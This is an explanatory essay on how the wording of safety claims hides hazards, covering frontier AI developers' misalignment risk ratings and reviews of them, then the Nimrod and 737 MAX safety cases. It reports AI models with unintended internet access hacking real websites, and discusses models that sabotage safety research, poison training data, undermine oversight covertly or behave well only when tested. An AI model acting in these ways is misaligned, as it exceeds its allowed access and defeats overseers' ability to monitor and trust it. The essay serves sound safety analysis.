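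OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, set a numerical threshold. It would accept a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

This table shows how far the wording of each claim settles the seven elements from the insulin pump example:

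| Element | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Fixed: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Fixed: Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Open: any model with High capability | Partly: Grok, no version |
| Property | Partly: "later catastrophic outcomes" | Partly: catastrophic harm, mainly by eight listed routes | Fixed: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Partly: lying in a test, not the harm that lies cause |
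| Acceptance criterion | Open: "very low" | Open: "low" | Open: "sufficiently minimize" | Fixed: below one in two |
| Environment | Partly: internal and external use | Partly: internal and external use | Open | Fixed: the test |
| Period | Fixed: summer 2025, and later models within a stated scope | Fixed: 15 July 2026 | Open | Open |
| Confidence | Open | Partly: mixed into "low" | Open | Open |
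| Decision | Partly: practice for future duties | Partly: regular review of models in use | Fixed: release | Fixed: deployment |

xAI's criterion is the easiest to check and the least informative about harm. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and nobody could tell from the score what those lies might lead to. OpenAI defines the harm well, but "sufficiently minimize" is as vague as "acceptably safe".

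### From "very low" to "low"

Readers can tell from Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misalignment that the risk rose during 2026, but not by how much. In a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the risk "very low" but higher than before. Anthropic changed the rating to "low" in August.

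The scope of the claim also changed. The threat Anthropic described in February included models that make "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The August report defines misalignment as a computation that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This definition makes the claim more precise, but the claim would no longer cover an agent that carelessly deleted the results of a safety experiment.

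Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part, it reasons with this product:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula is sound, but Anthropic fills it in with words rather than numbers. It considers unknown, severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases mean a 1% chance and 60% prevention, the expected harm is 0.4% of the potential harm. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%, or 20 times less.

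Many of these estimates also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which could let a model undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges many other claims fail if this one is false. Misalignment would then be more probable, because Anthropic's failure to observe it would be weak evidence against it, and safeguards would be less likely to stop it.

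Anthropic concluded that the argument supported a rating of "very low", then raised the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. The caution is sensible, but the final rating combines the size of the risk with confidence in the estimate, which are separate in the insulin pump claim.

Another of Anthropic's claims is simply "Threat modeling is sufficient". Assurance 2.0 would call this a side-claim. It is meant to justify drawing conclusions about misalignment in general from eight routes to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Mowshowitz rejects it, arguing that Anthropic prepared specifically for these eight routes, so success against them is weak evidence about a route nobody expected.

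### Agreeing on "low" for different reasons

METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

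Two people can reach the same low figure from very different beliefs. These numbers are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR has published anything like them:

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is seriously misaligned | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that it is able to cause a catastrophe if so | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
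| Overall risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overall risk from a successor that is certainly able | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 |

Both assessors would approve the current model. If the next model is more capable but otherwise similar, the first assessor will see little change, while the second will want to stop. METR's position is closer to the second assessor's. Anthropic's position is less extreme than the first assessor's, because Anthropic also relies on limits to what its models can do, especially in secret.

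Evidence about those limits is getting weaker. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

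Other evidence also counts against relying on Anthropic's monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Mowshowitz points to evaluations in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it searched its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

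METR had raised fewer objections a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It read redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found most of the evidence clearly presented but some of the reasoning weak. The main disagreement was over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

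In May, METR (2026) examined a different claim, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was "very low", and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement matters even if everyone accepts the overall rating, because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

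These reviews suggest that Anthropic's arguments have not kept pace with its models, but the reviews are not strictly comparable because METR had different access each time. The October 2026 review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### What the law defines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but does not set how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the law's threshold for a frontier model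 as 10^26 computing operations in training.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An AI agent that disabled millions of computers by mistake, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did, would probably not count, however large the loss.

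New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed it with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and later amended it to match California's.

These thresholds are far below OpenAI's. An accident that killed 500 people could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not "severe harm" under OpenAI's 2025 framework. A statement that OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm therefore doesn't cover everything California treats as catastrophic.

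The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to define and justify their own criteria for accepting each systemic risk. The criteria normally consist of measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers must also add a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and identify for themselves the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold.

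ONR's draft limits for large nuclear accidents show what all three leave open:

| Rule | How severe? | How probable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | No limit; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" to count |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | No limit |
| EU code of practice | No figure | The developer sets and justifies a criterion, usually a level of capability |
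| ONR's draft principles | 100 or more deaths | Unacceptable above one in 100,000 per year for a site; broadly acceptable below one in 10 million |

Suppose two AI developers adopt California's definition of catastrophe. One accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the other accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Over ten years, these add up to chances of about 1% and 0.001%, yet both developers can describe the risk as low.

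Legislators have good reasons to hesitate before copying ONR's column of probabilities. Nuclear engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves from long records, but nobody has a comparable record of misaligned AI. A developer forced to state a probability might produce a figure as poorly grounded as the shuttle managers' one in 100,000. But legislators could set a limit and still let developers report a range, or admit that they can't yet show they meet the limit.

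### Why developers hedge and redact

Some vague wording reflects real uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers don't know how often their models are misaligned in ways they have never observed, so a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely" honestly describes a weak estimate. A probability range would be just as honest and easier to challenge.

Developers keep details secret for both commercial and safety reasons. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Developers also fear that publishing detailed tests for dangerous knowledge would help people who want to misuse it.

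Both are reasons to withhold evidence, but they don't explain why the top-level claim lacks a limit. A developer could publish a limit such as "less than one in 10,000 per year" without revealing its training methods or how to make a weapon.

Developers also want to be able to revise their commitments. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company had to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in order to stay flexible. A company may learn that an old threshold was badly chosen, but outsiders can't rely on the commitment if the company can replace the threshold whenever a model is about to cross it.

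The law may add to the incentive. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. A claim that risk is "low" is harder to prove false than a numerical limit, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend "low". SB 53 also permits redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and security, but developers must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow.

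Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to verify developers' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would rather investigators produced and published much more evidence, so that readers could form their own views without trusting an evaluator's judgement.

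METR reports that much of the evidence redacted at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers who see only the conclusion cannot choose another interpretation. Publishing evidence would help, but investigators still need to know which claim the evidence is supposed to test. For example, a record of 100 monitored incidents could support a claim that monitoring works or undermine a claim that the model behaves well.

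### A proposal for reproducible safety claims

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should require authors to make safety claims reproducible. They identify five principal types of claim, sorted by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Type | Example | What developers usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the raters' instructions and the reason for the threshold |
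| Effect of alignment training | Training cuts toxic outputs by 80% | The reward model, which scores outputs during training, and the test procedure |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The test protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts and the scoring rules |
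| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and access for independent testers |

The risk summary has the most influence on governance and is the hardest to reproduce. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this an "evidential inversion" because researchers in most of machine learning expect more consequential claims to come with more disclosure.

Under their proposal, authors would list every safety claim and attach a scope statement specifying which version they tested, where they tested it, which other components were running, and what uncertainty remains. Authors would then choose one of three levels of disclosure for each claim. By default, they would publish everything needed to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, they could show the material to a confidential panel and publish a summary. If even a panel couldn't see it, they could still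 mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

The last rule is the most useful part of the proposal, because a developer that kept its evidence private would have to make a weaker claim.

However, the proposal would not reach the claims that matter most, because companies publish risk reports and system cards themselves and don't need a conference to accept them. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. The prospect of that legitimacy may persuade a company to disclose more about a training method, but Anthropic could publish another rating of "low" without submitting anything.

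A reproducible evaluation can still miss the skill it is supposed to measure, in which case independent researchers will get the same misleading score. A claim with exact figures can also be carelessly worded. In a sample submission, Vishwarupe and colleagues include a claim, with a confidence interval, that training "reduces" a model's rate of refusing dangerous requests from 71% to 94%, when they evidently meant "raises".

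### The critique from established safety practice

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York object to how AI developers and safety institutes have borrowed the safety case. They point out that writers on frontier AI justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails if the writers leave out the methods that produced that record.

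Feakins and colleagues think the most important omission is everything that happens before deployment. In established practice, a safety case covers a system from its design until it goes out of service. Many AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where engineers test how an engine withstands a bird strike but rely mainly on decisions made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. An AI developer could similarly remove information about weapons from the training data, or decide against an architecture that would make a model's reasoning harder to read.

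They also found a diagram in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

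The critique fits Google DeepMind's case, which depended on tests of a finished model, but it fits Anthropic's August report less well because that report included a separate claim that Anthropic's training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown misalignment across many situations. Anthropic also disclosed mistakes in training, though disclosing mistakes is different from designing training to prevent them. Mowshowitz lists several of these mistakes, including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

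Claims about deployment have a practical advantage. The decision to deploy happens on a known date, so reviewers know what the claim has to support. But a claim about public release would not have covered Model 2, which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to use only internally.

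## How do precise claims lose important hazards?

A claim about public release is easy to check, but it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. A precise claim loses hazards in this way whenever it covers less than the wording it replaced and no side-claim covers the difference.

### Seven changes of wording

Reliability is easier to test than safety, so authors often claim reliability instead. "The lift does not injure passengers" becomes "The lift completes 99.99% of journeys without a breakdown". A lift whose doors close hard enough to break an arm can satisfy the second claim, because nothing has broken down. "The lift complies with standard Y" also leaves out any hazard the standard's committee did not consider. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) cited a former railway inspector,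 who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors checked compliance with the safety case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

An author can also narrow a claim from the whole system to one component. "The hospital gives patients the right dose" becomes "The pump delivers the dose that staff enter", which leaves out the hazard of staff entering the wrong dose. Bloomfield and Rushby describe drawing the system boundary too narrowly as a cause of failure in complex systems. For an AI service, they would include the channel that delivers updates, so that the analysis covers accidents like the CrowdStrike outage. A claim about only the software in Uber's test car would not have covered the distracted operator.

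Changing "All hazards are under control" to "All identified hazards are under control" limits the claim to the hazards analysts have found, so the less they search, the easier it is to support. A team that finds ten of a system's 40 hazards and controls all ten can make this claim, but a team that finds 38 and controls 37 can't. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the UK's regulator of military flying, summarises a related warning by Tim Kelly about authors who write that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and refer readers to the hazard log, although the argument is often less straightforward than that.

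When an author sets a severity threshold, the claim no longer covers harms below it. For example, "The medical chatbot does not cause serious harm" might become "The medical chatbot does not cause an incident that kills more than 100 people". The second claim would still be true if the chatbot's bad advice killed 500 patients one at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar objection to the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies made at an international summit in 2024. They argue that the commitments focus too narrowly on existential risks from malicious users and neglect harms that imperfect AI can cause without malice, such as unemployment, worse performance at work and mistrust of institutions.

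Dividing a safety claim into categories can omit causes that act together. For example, "The tunnel is safe" might become "The tunnel is safe in a fire, and it is safe in a flood". Neither part covers a flood that stops the smoke fans during a fire, which would make the fire much deadlier. Analysts who consider combinations often multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent. Two independent events, each with a probability of one in 1,000, coincide with a probability of one in a million. If the first event causes the second half the time, that probability is one in 2,000, or 500 times as high. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, quotes guidance that tells aviation engineers to check for independence, and asks whether independence held for a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. An unwanted command from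 that function could itself push the aircraft out of its normal range of flight.

A precise claim can miss a hazard because it covers too short a period. Suppose "The hip implant does not harm patients" is narrowed to "Fewer than 1% of patients need further surgery within a year". If 0.5% need it within a year and 20% within ten years, the narrower claim is true but leaves out most of the harm. A claim can also end seconds too early. One about how Cruise's taxi behaved up to a collision would not have covered the moment afterwards when it drove forward with a pedestrian underneath.

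Finally, authors may choose a measure because somebody already collects the data. For example, the claim "Nurses make fewer medication errors" may become "Nurses report fewer medication errors". Suppose errors rise from 100 to 120 a month while the share that nurses report falls from 50% to 30%. Reports then fall from 50 to 36, which looks like a 28% improvement. Similarly, Waymo's injury rates did not show that its cars were passing stopped school buses.

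### What the reactor claim leaves out

The precise claim in the invented reactor case was that the protection system fails to trip with probability below 0.001 per demand, for the listed trip conditions at plant X. That claim could be true while people came to harm in any of these ways:

| Cause of harm | How the wording omits it | What the side-claim has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious trip | It replaces safety with reliability at one task | Failure to trip is the only way the system could contribute to serious harm |
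| A demand that is not on the list | It replaces all trip conditions with listed ones | The list is complete |
| A cyberattack | It uses a failure rate that testers can measure with random demands | The system stays as the analysts described it |
| A failure shared with the backup system | It lets one system stand for all the plant's protection | The permitted rate of failed trips is acceptable, given what the backup would do |

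A spurious trip is an unneeded shutdown. A system that tripped the reactor every hour would satisfy the claim, because it would hardly ever fail to trip when it should. But each trip puts stress on the plant and relies on cooling equipment that may fail. Suppose one trip in 10,000 leads to a serious accident for this reason. Ten spurious trips a year would then cause one such accident per 1,000 years on average, the same rate the author accepted for failed trips.

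The claim could even encourage designers to make spurious trips more common. Suppose the system has four sensor channels, and each independently misses a dangerous reading with probability 0.01. If any one channel can trip the reactor, the probability that the system fails to trip is one in 100 million. If two channels must agree, the probability is about four in a million. Both designs easily meet the limit of 0.001, but the first shuts down the reactor whenever a single channel gives a false alarm. A designer who considered only the claim would have no reason to prefer the second.

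An unlisted demand could cause more failed trips than all the listed ones combined. If an unlisted demand arises once in 50 years and the system never responds to it, it alone causes one failed trip per 50 years, which is 20 times the accepted rate. More tests would not reveal the problem, because the testers work from the same list.

In a cyberattack, the failure and the demand may have the same cause. An intruder could raise the temperature at which the system trips and then make the reactor overheat. The system would fail every time, although its failure rate for ordinary demands would still be below 0.001. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns harm a system does to its environment, from security, which concerns harm the environment does to the system. If separate teams handle them, each may assume the other is covering this attack.

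A shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of a backup. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together only once in a million if they are independent. But if one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a fire in a shared cable duct, both fail about once in 10,000 demands. That is 100 times as often, even though each system still meets its own limit of one failure in 1,000 demands.

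### Nimrod XV230: hazards left open

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and that a hot-air duct had ignited it. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

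BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

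At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised.

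The safety case also contained definite statements that were false, as the Military Aviation Authority explains:

| Statement in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither detection nor suppression |
| The hot duct was in use only when the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
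| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone with the maintenance records could have questioned the leak rate. If it applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have to fly 26 million hours a year to have one leak a fortnight. That would take nearly 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. If it applied to each coupling, the discrepancy would be smaller, because an aircraft has many couplings. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

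A claim about reliability would not have revealed the danger either. The Military Aviation Authority reports that it was "at least as likely as not" that nothing on XV230 had technically failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. If nothing had failed, every part could have met its reliability target on the day the aircraft exploded.

People at all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it came from before the aircraft had permanent refuelling equipment and before the RAF began using its Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s. XV230 entered service in 1969, about 20 years before the equipment was fitted.

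Precise wording did not cause this loss, although one precise statement may have made it more likely. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the false statement about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking more about fire. The other definite statements gave people a chance to discover the problem, but nobody took it. The overall conclusion that the aircraft was "safe" did not visibly conflict with 40% of the hazards being open. If the top-level claim had been "BAE Systems has assessed and closed every hazard", the company's own reports would have contradicted it.

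### Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS activated when a single sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people.

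Indonesia and Ethiopia led the accident investigations, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the hazard. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". This rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

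The rating mattered because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, no single fault in an airliner is allowed to cause a catastrophe. A faulty sensor would only give pilots more work if they always responded promptly, but it could destroy the aircraft if they did not, and a design that depended on one sensor would then be unacceptable. The assumption about how pilots would respond therefore affected how much protection the equipment needed. The FAA (2022) later listed the single sensor as a safety issue, along with MCAS's repeated commands and its authority to move the stabiliser.

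Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a flight simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could set MCAS off. The pilots saw a wheel turn beside them, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. In the real flights, the fault also made the column shake, a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

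Boeing told the NTSB that the test concerned how pilots respond to stabiliser movement, whatever its cause. In effect, the company replaced "Pilots respond correctly when the sensor fails" with "Pilots respond correctly when the stabiliser moves". The two claims are equivalent only if the other effects of a sensor failure don't influence the pilots.

The flight records suggest that they did. Three crews faced the fault, and none responded as Boeing had assumed:

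| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several activations, then switched off the stabiliser's motor | The aircraft landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 activations in six minutes, the last few only partly | The aircraft crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Apparently switched off the motor, then switched it on again | MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed |

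After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing also began updating the software, but until it installed the update, safety still depended on pilots recognising the problem in time.

Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and the company used them for all its models. The NTSB was therefore concerned that manufacturers might have made the same error in other aircraft.

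Precise wording contributed to this loss. "Major" had a defined meaning, and engineers used the rating to decide what the design had to achieve, so the mistake about pilots affected the design. A vague statement that crews could cope would have hidden the same mistake and been harder to refute. Because FAA guidance stated that the pilot "will take immediate action", the NTSB could compare this assumption with the flight records. It did so after both crashes, but a simulator test that reproduced the faulty sensor and all its alerts could have checked the assumption before the aircraft entered service.

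### Do safety cases invite their authors to look for support?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the safety case itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns of confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. A more precise top-level claim would not remove this tendency, and might only make it clearer to the author which evidence to look for.

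Haddon-Cave found much the same problem in military aviation. Authors argued that an aircraft was safe and did not examine what could make it unsafe, so their safety cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies". Diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation posed a similar risk, because they began with the conclusion the author wanted.

A vague claim can hide omissions just as well as a precise one. An author who starts from "The Nimrod is safe" has as much reason to look for supporting evidence as one who starts from a leak rate, and a reviewer has less to test. A maintenance engineer could refute "one leak in a million flying hours" with a year's records, but to refute "safe", the engineer would first have to persuade everyone that the actual leak rate was unacceptable.

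Leveson prefers regulators to require a specific process. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that such a process avoids confirmation bias because it doesn't let developers select what to show the regulator. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why, in that case, the bias did not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs.

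The 737 MAX counts against Leveson's argument. Boeing followed a standard assessment process but still tested its assumption about pilots under conditions that made a correct response easier. This doesn't prove that anyone was biased, but it shows that people following a process still have to choose which failures to simulate, and that they can choose badly even when they aren't writing a safety case.

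Leveson could still be right that the problem is worse with safety cases. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a later message on the same list, interprets the criticism as a claim that people working under a safety case regime are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is safe than people working under a regime where they apply required measures and record doing so. The histories of the Nimrod and the 737 MAX can't settle whether that is true. Researchers would need to compare similar systems under both regimes and account for differences in how well regulators enforce each.

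Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger, but reject the criticism that authors write safety cases only at the end of development. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, calling them "invaluable" when used properly, but proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

Confirmation bias may explain why so many people expected the Nimrod to be safe, but it only partly explains the failures in its safety case. The analysts had found hazard H73 and recorded it as open. That information did not protect the crew, because BAE Systems concealed how much work remained and the people who approved the case did not read the reports properly.

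## How can omitted hazards be found and kept in view?

Authors have to find missing hazards and, as the Nimrod case showed, keep each one where reviewers will notice it until someone has dealt with it.

Keeping the vague claim at the top of the safety case helps people find omitted hazards and keep them in view. Suppose a library claims only that its lift breaks down on fewer than one journey in 10,000. If the doors break a visitor's arm, the visitor has no claim to dispute. But if the library uses that claim to support a broader one, "The lift is acceptably safe", someone has to justify the step from one to the other, and the visitor can object to that step.

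### Repairing a concretion step

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer records such an objection as a defeater and attaches it to the step. Until someone investigates the defeater, the method's software marks the claim above the step as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*).

For the lift, the defeater is "A lift that never breaks down can still injure people". An engineer measures the doors' closing force at 300 newtons, twice the limit in the library's own rules. This confirms the doubt, so the library has to adjust the door motor as well as the argument.

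The author can add the missing claim below the step by extending the precise claim: "The lift breaks down on fewer than one journey in 10,000, and its doors never press on anyone with more than 150 newtons." A decomposition then splits this claim into two parts, each with its own evidence.

Alternatively, the author can add a claim above the existing argument. The breakdown rate now supports only a weaker conclusion, "The lift is acceptably safe, apart from its doors". A new step combines this with "The doors are acceptably safe" to reach the original claim. Bloomfield and Rushby see it as an advantage that the author adds to the original argument without rewriting it. But the author must include the words "apart from its doors", because otherwise the breakdown rate would count as evidence about the doors.

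The second repair also requires a precise version of the vague claim "The doors are acceptably safe". The new step needs a side-claim that the two parts cover the whole lift, including hazards that involve both, such as doors that open when the lift has stopped between floors.

Bloomfield and colleagues give an example of a claim that omits a time period. An electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. The defeater that any of them could fail soon shows that the argument assumed, without saying so, that "OK" meant "OK now". Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers the doubt about the bulb, but not those about the switch and wiring. The electrician therefore has to define how long the light should last and argue separately about the present and the future.

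After a repair, the author can mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment. Later reviewers with the same worry can then see how the author answered it.

### What can a hazard search establish?

A safety case that addresses hazards one by one includes a side-claim that its list of hazards is complete. The usual evidence for that claim is the record of a systematic hazard analysis.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design part by part, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with what each part is meant to do. For an insulin pump, "no flow" suggests a blocked tube, "more flow" an overdose and "reverse flow" blood entering the tube. The team then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

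System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts with the losses to avoid and a diagram of which people and components control which others. Analysts ask of each command in the diagram when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. This can reveal accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts of a driverless taxi would ask when pulling over is dangerous, but they would still have to think of the answer "when someone is under the car".

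A HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended design, so it may overlook harm that occurs when everything works as intended. STPA analysts may overlook a person or component missing from their diagram, such as a contractor who can change the pump's settings remotely.

Using both methods allows a rough estimate of what remains. Suppose HAZOP finds 40 hazards, STPA finds 45, and 30 are on both lists. HAZOP has found two-thirds of the hazards on the STPA list. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 60:

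40 × 45 / 30 = 60

The two lists contain 55 different hazards, so about five remain to be found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals they catch a second time. The estimate assumes that finding a hazard by one method makes it no more likely that the other method will find it. If both teams work from the same outdated drawings, they will miss the same hazards. Their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

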